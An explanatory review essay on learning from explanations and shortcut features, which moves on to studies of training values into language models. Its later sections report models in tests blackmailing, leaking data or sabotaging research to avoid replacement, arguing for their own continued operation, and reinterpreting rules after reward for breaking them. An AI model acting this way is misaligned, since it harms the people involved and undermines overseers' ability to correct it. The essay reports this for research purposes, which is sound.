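Few neural networks learn by adding conditions to rules. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory that also covers gradient penalties. It treats an explanation as a constraint on the model, for example that the model's input gradient should be close to zero for the background of an image. This leaves a smaller set of models to choose from in training, and fewer of them fit the training data by luck.

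In the linear model from the worked example on gradient penalties, a real feature $x_1$ and a shortcut $x_2$ always agree in training. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the labels perfectly, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). If an explanation also requires the slope for $x_2$ to be zero, only (1, 0) is left. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so one explained example is enough.

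For the general case, let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all models under consideration and $\mathcal{H}_\tau$ the set of those that violate the explanations by no more than $\tau$ on average. Pukdee and colleagues consider a model $h$ that has the lowest training error on $n$ labeled examples among those that satisfy the constraint on $k$ explained ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new data is limited by

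$$\text{err}(h) \le \text{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}) + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\tau+\varepsilon_k}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term is the lowest error that any model in the smaller set can reach. In the second term, $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels on $n$ examples. If they can fit random labels well, a good fit to the real labels proves little. The third term allows for an unlucky sample, and $\varepsilon_k$ is a margin of error that shrinks as people explain more examples. Without explanations, the limit has nearly the same form but uses the full set $\mathcal{H}$.

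The main gain is in the second term. One theorem covers linear models whose weights must point within an angle $\tau$ of a given direction. With many features, this constraint multiplies the usual limit on $R_n$ by about $\sin\tau$. An explanation accurate to 0.1 radians, or about six degrees, therefore shrinks the limit to about a tenth. The limit otherwise falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so getting the same reduction from labels alone would take about 100 times as many labels.

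### Diminishing returns

The formula also implies that explanations help less as $n$ grows, because $R_n$ approaches zero for both the full set and the smaller one, leaving less for the constraint to reduce. More explanations make $\varepsilon_k$ smaller, but this changes little once the set contains only similar models. A wrong or overly strict explanation can do harm by excluding the best models, which raises the first term.

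The experiments fit this account. Pukdee and colleagues gave a linear model the exact slopes, so it had only a constant left to learn, and it did much better than with labels alone. For small neural networks, explanations helped most when labels were scarce. With enough labels, a method that used unlabeled data but no explanations did as well as the one with explanations.

They also used text from YouTube and Yelp to test rough explanations taken from simple heuristics, such as checking whether a review contains "delicious". Their method alternates between finding a model that satisfies the explanations and training a second model on both the labels and the first model's predictions. It beat the alternatives, including a direct penalty, for most amounts of labeled data.

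However, the theorem applies to new data from the same source as the training data. In the linear example, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally accurate on such data and differ only on a shifted test. The diminishing returns therefore apply to ordinary accuracy and to the number of labels saved. If a shortcut never fails in training, an explanation that rules it out is equally valuable however many labels the training data contain.

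### Targets, inputs and priors

The theory assumes that someone has already translated the explanation into a constraint. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, asked what happens when the model has to work out the meaning itself. They distinguish three roles for explanations in training:

- **Target.** The model learns to produce the explanation, as in self-rationalization.
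- **Input.** The model reads the explanation before it answers.
- **Prior.** The explanation changes which models training favors. Gradient penalties, contrast examples and labeling rules all work this way.

In principle, the same information can serve in more than one role. To get a learner to fit a line with a particular slope, a teacher can add a made-up data point, which is a target, or change the learner's initial assumptions about the slope, which is a prior. But using an explanation as a prior requires a way to translate it into a constraint on the model, which researchers usually supply by hand. When the explanation is an input, the model has to learn how to interpret it from the labels.

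Hase and Bansal chose inputs, partly because earlier studies had found no gain in accuracy from using explanations as targets. Explaining every test example would be expensive, and the explanations might reveal the labels. Their system therefore looks up explanations that people gave for other examples:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{e} p(y \mid x, e)\, p(e \mid x)$$

A retrieval model estimates how relevant each stored explanation $e$ is to the input $x$, which gives $p(e \mid x)$. RoBERTa then predicts the label $y$ from the input and the explanation. The method sums over the few most relevant explanations, or small groups of them.

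### Counting integers

Hase and Bansal invented a task that let them control exactly what an explanation contributes. Each input is a sequence of 20 integers, and the first integer, the index, determines which numbers matter. For index 962, the explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). If the second integer in the sequence is 1, the label depends on whether the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. If the second integer is 2, the label depends on whether there are more 17s than 27s.

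The training set had 5,000 sequences with 500 different indexes, so each index occurred only ten times. Because the four numbers were random, RoBERTa had to infer them from those ten sequences or get them from an explanation.

Without explanations, RoBERTa's accuracy was 62.2%, rising to 87.11% with 50,000 training sequences. With retrieved explanations, it exceeded 98% using only 5,000 sequences. Even if an explained example had cost ten times as much as a plain one, explanations would therefore have produced higher accuracy for the same money.

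These explanations were unusually good because they contained everything missing from the input. When Hase and Bansal shifted each number at random by up to 2, accuracy fell to about 92% even with perfect retrieval. Retrieval also depended on the index in each sequence. Without it, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7% because the system could not match explanations to sequences.

### No gain on real datasets

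They then tried the same method on e-SNLI, which includes explanations written by crowd workers, and on SemEval and TACRED, where the task is to identify how two things in a sentence are related.

| Dataset | Training examples | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.83% | 85.04% |
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.06% | 91.41% |
| SemEval | 5,000 | 75.21% | 75.73% |
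| SemEval | 7,016 | 76.94% | 76.91% |
| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.24% | 84.51% |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 88.29% | 88.59% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. By contrast, doubling the plain TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by a significant 1.28 points. SemEval and TACRED had only 203 and 169 explanations, which may have been too few, but e-SNLI had one for every training example.

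Hase and Bansal concluded from the counting task that retrieved explanations help only under six conditions:

1. The explanation makes it easier to infer something useful that the model can't readily get from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature, like the index, links new inputs to the right explanations.
3. Explanations of some examples are relevant to others.
4. The classifier knows how to interpret the explanations or can learn to.
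5. The classifier is already fairly good before the retrieval model starts training.
6. The retrieval model is already fairly good before the classifier starts training.

They believe the real datasets fail at least one of these conditions, but their experiments don't show which. e-SNLI may fail the first condition, since one of its explanations is "Not all babies are blonde", which is information a pretrained language model probably already contains. The last two conditions apply only to systems that learn to retrieve.

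### Explanations of features that always agree

The fourth condition comes from the experiment most relevant to shortcuts. In the counting task, the pair of numbers that doesn't determine the label can act as a shortcut. Comparing how often these two numbers appear normally matches the label only half the time, but Hase and Bansal made a second training set in which it always did. Whenever there were more 80s than 40s, there were also more 17s than 27s. They left the test data unchanged, so a model could do well only by comparing the right pair.

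To rule out retrieval errors, they always supplied a correct explanation. One version contained all four numbers, and the other contained only the two that determined the label.

| Explanation | Shortcut matches the label half the time in training | Shortcut always matches the label in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four numbers | over 99% | about 75% |
| Only the two that matter | about 75% | about 75% |

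A model would get 75% accuracy by answering "yes" whenever either pair gives a "yes". It would be right on the half of the test where the pairs agree, and on half of the remaining cases. So RoBERTa had probably learned which numbers to count, but not which pair to use.

If the two pairs always agree in training, the labels don't reward a model for following the explanation instead of the shortcut. Supplying an explanation as an input therefore doesn't solve the problem in the last row of the agreement table, because the model needs some examples where the pairs conflict to learn to use the explanation. The longer explanations still worked well as long as the agreement was less than perfect.

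The failure of the shorter explanations is more surprising, because they contained exactly the right pair and in the first column the training data had plenty of conflicts. Hase and Bansal point out that people read such an explanation as an instruction to count those two numbers, but in RoBERTa's input it was two more integers at the end of a list, distinguished only by a separator.

More data might have helped. When Hase and Bansal added 5 to every number in the longer explanations in another test, RoBERTa struggled to use them with few examples but learned the correct interpretation with more. Hase and Bansal also suggest that large language models learn to interpret explanations during pretraining, from text in which instructions precede the tasks they describe. A model could then interpret explanations even when its data has no conflicts from which to learn how.

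### Agents that describe what they see

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, got the opposite result with equally confounded features. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Each agent moved around a simple two-dimensional room with four objects and got a reward for touching the odd one out.

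In training, the correct object differed from the other three in color, shape and texture all at once, so the agents couldn't tell from the reward which feature mattered. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. The agents also learned to output short explanations, such as that an object was correct because it was uniquely red. Each agent's explanations mentioned only one of the three features. The explanations were training targets, not inputs, and the test didn't use them.

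| Feature | Choices based on it, no explanations | Choices based on it, after explanations of that feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Color | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Without explanations, agents preferred color, the easiest feature to learn. Agents that learned to describe a particular feature in their explanations mostly chose by that feature, although the rewards were the same in every case. Each result is an average of only three runs, but the differences are far larger than the variation between runs.

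Lampinen and colleagues ran more controls on related tasks in the same kind of room. Random explanations unrelated to the objects present didn't help, so the benefit didn't come from having an extra task to learn. Giving the agent explanations as inputs didn't help either, and it interfered with learning when the agent also had to output them, probably because the agent could copy them.

In a further experiment, agents learned to separate confounded features themselves. They had three trials in which they could change one object's color, shape or texture and see whether making it unique in that way earned a reward. A fourth trial tested whether they had identified the rewarded feature, which varied between episodes. On the harder version, agents trained with explanations succeeded 90.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for those trained without them. An agent that can experiment doesn't have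 to wait for data in which the features conflict, but these agents needed explanations to learn how to experiment.

### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in many ways, including model type and data, so they can't isolate a single cause, but the most likely one is the role of the explanations. An agent that has to output "red" for red objects must learn to recognize color. Lampinen and colleagues note that although the correct object was always unique in all three ways, colors and shapes recombined across episodes. A red object might be a triangle in one episode and a square in the next. The explanations therefore served as labels for color in data where color and shape varied independently. RoBERTa, by contrast, could learn what the explanations meant only from the labels, which were equally consistent with the shortcut.

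The explanations also conveyed a simpler message, because each agent's explanations pointed to the same feature throughout training, whereas in the counting task the relevant numbers changed with every index.

Even so, the training did not guarantee that agents would choose by the feature they described. An agent could have described color and chosen by shape without losing any reward. Most agents used the feature they described, perhaps because they learned to produce explanations well before they mastered the main task, so that feature was the first one available to them.

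The benefit of learning to explain also didn't carry over reliably to language models. Ross, Peters and Marasović trained models to explain their answers on e-SNLI, and the effect on the models' reliance on shortcuts was inconsistent. Lampinen and colleagues' agents started without any knowledge of language or of the objects, whereas these models were pretrained and could presumably recognize both the shortcuts and the real evidence from the start. Learning to explain may therefore have changed less about which features the pretrained models used.

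### Small and unbalanced samples

When extra labels and explanations compete for the same budget, explanations should be the better use of it if the dataset is small. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, tested this with highlights on images. One task was to tell drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads. The highlight marked a corner of the triangle or part of the curve.

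The method alternates between two steps. The first updates the whole network on the labels, as in ordinary training. The second hides everything outside the highlighted part of the image and computes the network's internal features for what is left. A small added layer then learns to turn the features of the full image into those of the highlighted part. Only this layer changes in the second step, so that the two goals don't make conflicting changes to the same weights.

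The table gives average accuracy over 30 networks on clean test images. For the last two columns, all the training images had a small square, on the left for foxes and on the right for cats.

| Training images | Labels only | With highlights | Labels only, planted shortcut | With highlights, planted shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 59.4% | 75.0% | 62.0% | 72.9% |
| 100 | 62.1% | 79.9% | 57.0% | 72.7% |
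| 500 | 75.4% | 87.4% | 61.1% | 69.8% |
| 1,000 | 83.7% | 90.3% | 60.1% | 72.8% |

Without the shortcut, the benefit of highlights shrank from 15.6 points with 50 images to 6.6 points with 1,000, as the theory predicts. With the shortcut, 20 times as many labels brought no improvement, as the calculation for perfect agreement implies. Highlights raised accuracy by about 9 to 16 points, but more highlighted images didn't help further. At 1,000 images, accuracy was still more than 17 points lower than without the shortcut, so the highlights apparently removed only part of the reliance on the square.

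Highlights also helped when the training set had nine cats for every fox. With 500 images, they raised accuracy on a balanced test from 72.5% to 80.6%, but with 1,000 images they raised it only from 82.2% to 82.4%. Highlighting only the foxes, which meant five images out of 50, gave a smaller improvement over labels alone.

To check whether the networks used the shape of the head, Tao and Shokri removed the bodies from the test images. Networks trained on 50 balanced images were 58.7% accurate with labels only and 77.2% accurate with highlights. This is better evidence than an attribution map, but they didn't include random highlights as a control. Results also varied more between runs for networks trained on labels alone, with a standard deviation of 12 to 15 points, compared with 1 to 3 points for those trained with highlights. Tao and Shokri picked the best of nine combinations of learning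 rates for their own method and don't describe a similar search for training on labels alone. Some of the gain may therefore reflect steadier training. The 2017 gradient penalty rarely beat labels alone in their experiments, even with planted squares, which it had handled well in several earlier studies.

Tao and Shokri argue that highlights are also cheaper than additional labels. They price a label at 1.2 cents and a highlight at 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs 4.8 cents. Fifty highlighted images gave about the same accuracy as 500 images with labels only, and would cost $2.40 instead of $6.00. But 500 highlighted images, which would cost $24, did slightly worse than 1,500 images with labels only, which would cost $18 and reached 88.1% accuracy. On this task, highlights saved money only when the dataset was small. These prices leave out the cost of finding the images, which may be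 the main constraint for a rare disease, for example.

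## What this record suggests for training values into language models

Developers of language models run into confounded features when they teach a model how to behave. They first pretrain it to predict text, then fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are example conversations where an assistant behaves as they want. Suppose that in every demonstration the assistant refuses to falsify a record. A model could learn to be honest, or only to obey company rules. Both values fit every demonstration, just as color and shape both picked out the odd object for Lampinen and colleagues' agents. More demonstrations of the same kind won't show the model which value the developers intend, but including the assistant's reason for refusing might.

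### Wrong goals as shortcuts

An experiment with a video game shows the link between shortcuts and goals most clearly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which it must dodge enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent missed the coin and ran to the end. It still played well but pursued the wrong goal, a problem known as goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same example to explain one way AI systems can end up with goals their developers didn't intend.

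In CoinRun, more varied training solves the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. But this works only if someone knows that the coin and the end of the level coincide in training, and can move one of them. To do the same for values, a developer would have to think of situations where the honest action differs from the obedient one, then decide which is right.

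### Identical demonstrations, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, deliberately built a confounded dataset of conversations in which the assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences are consistent with valuing affordable things, favoring American things, or just liking certain cheeses.

The researchers first trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, each on synthetic documents about a different "model spec", a text that describes how a model should behave. One spec attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy consistently preferred more affordable options in areas such as art and transportation, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions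 on economic and cultural questions.

Models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations generalized better than models trained on the documents alone. So the conversations contributed to the generalization, even though the documents already stated the values outright. More than one value can fit the same behavior, and we would expect this result if a stated reason determines which one a model learns.

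Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model works as a company's e-mail agent, learns that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The new spec explained, among other things, how fear of termination can distort judgment. The demonstrations were short conversations that looked nothing like the tests. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

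| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the below | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

With enough data, the difference can disappear. On Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with written reasoning eventually did about as well as the combination, and both approached zero.

Another experiment compared three specs with the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misalignment, so part of the benefit of explanations may come from saying more about the rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage over subrules in reducing policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a rule to excuse a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% to 2%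 with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

The reason behind the rules mattered much less when later training rewarded breaking them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open OpenAI model on three constitutions, which serve the same purpose as a spec and contained the same five rules. One gave no reason to follow the rules, one gave only the reason that the constitution assigned them, and one derived four of them from the fifth, a preference for America. After reinforcement learning that rewarded rule-breaking, the three versions behaved much alike. In one of the two kinds of training, the reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning.

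This may have been a weak test of reasons. The third constitution justified avoiding harm by its effect on America's lead in AI. Such a reason might influence a model less than one about the people harmed, which Khursheed and colleagues didn't test.

### Ethical reasoning or better answers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included the reasons in the demonstrations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time on average.

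The researchers first had Claude respond to similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved correctly. Training on these lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully and to be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved correctly in these transcripts too, but wrote more about its ethical reasons. Training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%.

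| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Correct behavior in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct behavior with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

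In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the conversations are very different from the test. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution more closely. Training without that rewrite produced almost no improvement.

The advice also carried over better to other tests. Training on scenarios like the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training BERT on HANS templates produced a similarly narrow success.

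None of these comparisons separates the effect of giving reasons from the effect of generally better answers. Kutasov and colleagues checked that the amount of data wasn't responsible by repeating some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset. But the extra instructions changed the assistant's caution and openness as well as its reasons, and the rewrite could change anything in an answer. The first set of transcripts also contained some reasons. In one, the assistant refuses to sabotage a competitor because this would compromise its integrity.

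One control, equivalent to the shuffled explanations in e-SNLI, would pair each answer with the reasons from another dilemma. A fairer control might use answers that are just as thoughtful but don't give reasons. Kutasov and colleagues report neither, so their view that the reasons matter more than the actions is plausible but untested.

### Small experiments with fillers and swapped reasons

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) came closest to such a control in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 150 math problems with the final answer in a box, then asked it other kinds of questions, such as what gift to buy. They wanted the model to box every answer, but the examples also fit the narrower rule of boxing only answers to math problems. In some versions, every solution began with the same added sentence.

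| Added sentence | Boxed answers to non-math questions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10.3% |
| States that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| States that the model always puts in its full effort | 44.5% |
| Other fillers | 21.5–24.7% |

The sentence about boxes worked just as well when training ignored the boxed answers. But a sentence that doesn't mention boxes gave 62% of the improvement, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. It may encourage the model to treat any question as a problem with a formatted answer, so they don't consider it a neutral filler. More neutral fillers gave 13% to 17% of the improvement. In 2010, random sentences likewise produced part of the gain from highlights.

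The sentence that worked also gives a rule without the reason for it. It specifies how far the behavior extends, which the examples left open, but a model can follow it without having learned why anyone would want every answer in a box.

The other two experiments used fuller reasons. In one, GPT-4.1 wrote answers that gave weight to animal suffering, in response to everyday questions about food, pests and pets. For the control, it kept the recommendations but replaced the moral reasons with practical ones. For example, both versions advise moving a harmless spider outdoors, one because the spider might suffer and the other because this avoids a mess. Qwen3.5-4B's answers to new questions expressed more concern for animals after training on the moral reasons than after training on the practical ones.

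This control holds the recommended action fixed and changes the reason, which the comparisons in *Teaching Claude Why* don't do. However, the score measured how much concern for animals the answers expressed. A model trained on answers that mention suffering will probably mention it more, even if it recommends the same actions as before, so the result is weak evidence about behavior.

In the last experiment, the model learned to argue for its own continued operation. In 36 simulated conversations, it did so most strongly after training on the answers with the most explicit first-person reasons. The control answers also favored keeping the system running and cited the costs of a shutdown, so de la Fuente and Conmy don't consider this a clean test of the effect of reasons.

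They also found that training a model on another model's reasoned answers can reduce its accuracy. When Qwen3-32B trained on Claude's answers based on Li and colleagues' spec, its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from about 70% to 48%. When the training mix included some of Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions from the start, accuracy was 69% and the rate of harmful actions was only 4%.

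Further training on harmless, unrelated data also erased up to 88% of the improvement in a model trained on demonstrations alone, compared with 39% in one trained on the documents first. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Broad effects without the stated reasons

Other results from 2026 raise doubts about whether the content of such training explains its effects. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, including why they avoided the alternative, and another copy on as many documents about AI systems that choose badly. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. But the two copies scored about the same on most of the conversational tests, and both did at least as well there as a copy trained on neither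 set. Average scores didn't differ significantly when the models acted as agents.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making the topic of alignment more salient, however the AI systems in them behaved. Similarly, shuffled explanations sometimes beat real ones on HANS. OpenAI's result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues', because OpenAI used fictional scenarios and didn't follow them with demonstrations of good behavior.

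Teaching reasons in a separate stage may not be necessary either. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) supplemented ordinary reinforcement learning with a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction, without training on documents first. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model that had the same amount of training but none on these traits. Training on the traits in health conversations alone also improved behavior in other areas. But the training also rewarded the model for being able to explain its own thinking, so this isn't a test of training without reasons.

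Language models can pick up an attitude that their training examples rarely name. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one belief about oneself, such as being incapable, but words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. Training ten models on these reactions made answers that fit the belief 14 to 24 percentage points more common on other kinds of questions, including how to cope with a situation and explain it. Models trained on the belief of being incapable were also three to six times as likely as those trained on the opposite belief to say "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer.

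The small classifier that sorted stars from moons by location started with no knowledge of either. A pretrained model has already learned from human writing which attitudes go with which behavior, so it can infer an attitude from examples alone. Developers may therefore need to state fewer reasons, but reasons matter more when the model would otherwise infer the wrong attitude. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether stated reasons can correct such a mistake.

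### Why language models may use reasons better

One of Hase and Bansal's six preconditions is that the model can interpret explanations. Large language models are more likely than RoBERTa to meet it because they were trained on many explanations and the actions they explain. In the cheese experiment, written values changed what a model learned from identical data, even though no demonstration showed the two values in conflict. That result is the best reason to expect more from explanations now than the classifier results suggest.

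If the parallel holds, reasons should be most useful where no number of demonstrations would help. For example, an honest assistant and one that only avoids getting caught will act alike in every demonstration where someone can check, but a reason can describe the difference between them. Reasons are also much easier to collect now, because a language model can write them in place of the annotators whose time limited the earlier studies.

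This argument goes beyond the experiments. Only the cheese study tested values that implied the same behavior in every demonstration, and a preference for affordable things has little to do with safety. None of the studies tested whether giving a reason can make a model honest when the demonstrations are equally consistent with concealment.

### No mask and no agreed test

In the digit experiments, anyone could see that the gray squares were irrelevant, and nobody disputed which digit a picture showed. With values, it is less obvious which features are irrelevant, and people disagree about the right answers. A developer could remove a gray square by covering a corner of the picture, but can't edit a refusal in the same way to remove fear of punishment and leave concern for others. The developer can write that fear of punishment is a bad reason to refuse, but has no direct way to check that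 the model has stopped using it.

It is also hard to specify which other values should stay the same. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity of a model's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.45, though the highest possible was about 0.89.

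The result from Liu and colleagues suggests that a developer can't tell from the wording of a value what else the training will change. It doesn't show that explanations fail, because they trained on behavior, not on explanations.

Testing is difficult for a related reason. When people disagree about the right action in a dilemma, a test partly measures agreement with whoever wrote it. Even where nearly everyone agrees, as with blackmail or murder, scores can be unreliable. De la Fuente and Conmy found that an earlier automated grader had flagged about twice as many murder attempts as it should have. They also found that a gap of 8.3 points between two models shrank to 0.2 when both models were measured in the same session. Once developers train a model on scenarios like those in a test, a good score no longer shows how the model will behave elsewhere.

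### Stating a reason without acting on it

Like self-rationalizing classifiers, language models can state a sensible principle and then act on something else. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It answered that it would not respond to them, but it complied when a user asked for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

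The method samples a stated rule and a response separately, has a language model judge whether they match, and rewards the model being trained when they do. Training the model's stated rules to fit its behavior raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training its behavior to fit the rules cut failures on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, without many more refusals of harmless ones. Training can therefore close the gap between a model's stated rules and its behavior, at least for refusals, but this took comparing the two directly, which ordinary training on written reasons doesn't do.

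Having a model write out its reasons before acting doesn't reliably make its actions match the values it endorses. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which of ten values their advice should encourage in a dilemma, then measured how well the advice they gave matched their answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random answers get about 0.3, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.48. Reasoning first lowered the score in three of the four, for example from 0.45 to 0.42 in GPT-4o. These were small or older models, and the measure is strict, because advice that leaves out an endorsed value counts as a mismatch even if it doesn't contradict that value.

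Kutasov and colleagues considered the risk that a model might memorize the constitution without adopting it. Among their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they learned more than its wording. But even Claude Opus 4.5 still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

Goodhart's law, which Dembinsky and colleagues applied to attributions, is a reason to worry that training on written reasons could improve the reasons more than the behavior. But the main 2026 results measured harmful actions, which fell from 22% to 3% and from 68% to 5%, so the training changed more than the models' explanations. It is still unclear whether the reasons caused the change, and whether it would last in situations the tests don't cover.

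An experiment could address the first of these questions by combining the designs above. It would start with demonstrations that fit two values equally well, such as honesty and not getting caught. Copies of one model would train on the same demonstrated actions, accompanied by the right reasons, reasons from other dilemmas, equally careful text that gives no reasons, or nothing. The test would put the two values in conflict and score only what each copy does. If the copy trained with the right reasons was honest when nobody could check, and the others were not, the content of the reasons would be the best explanation for the difference.
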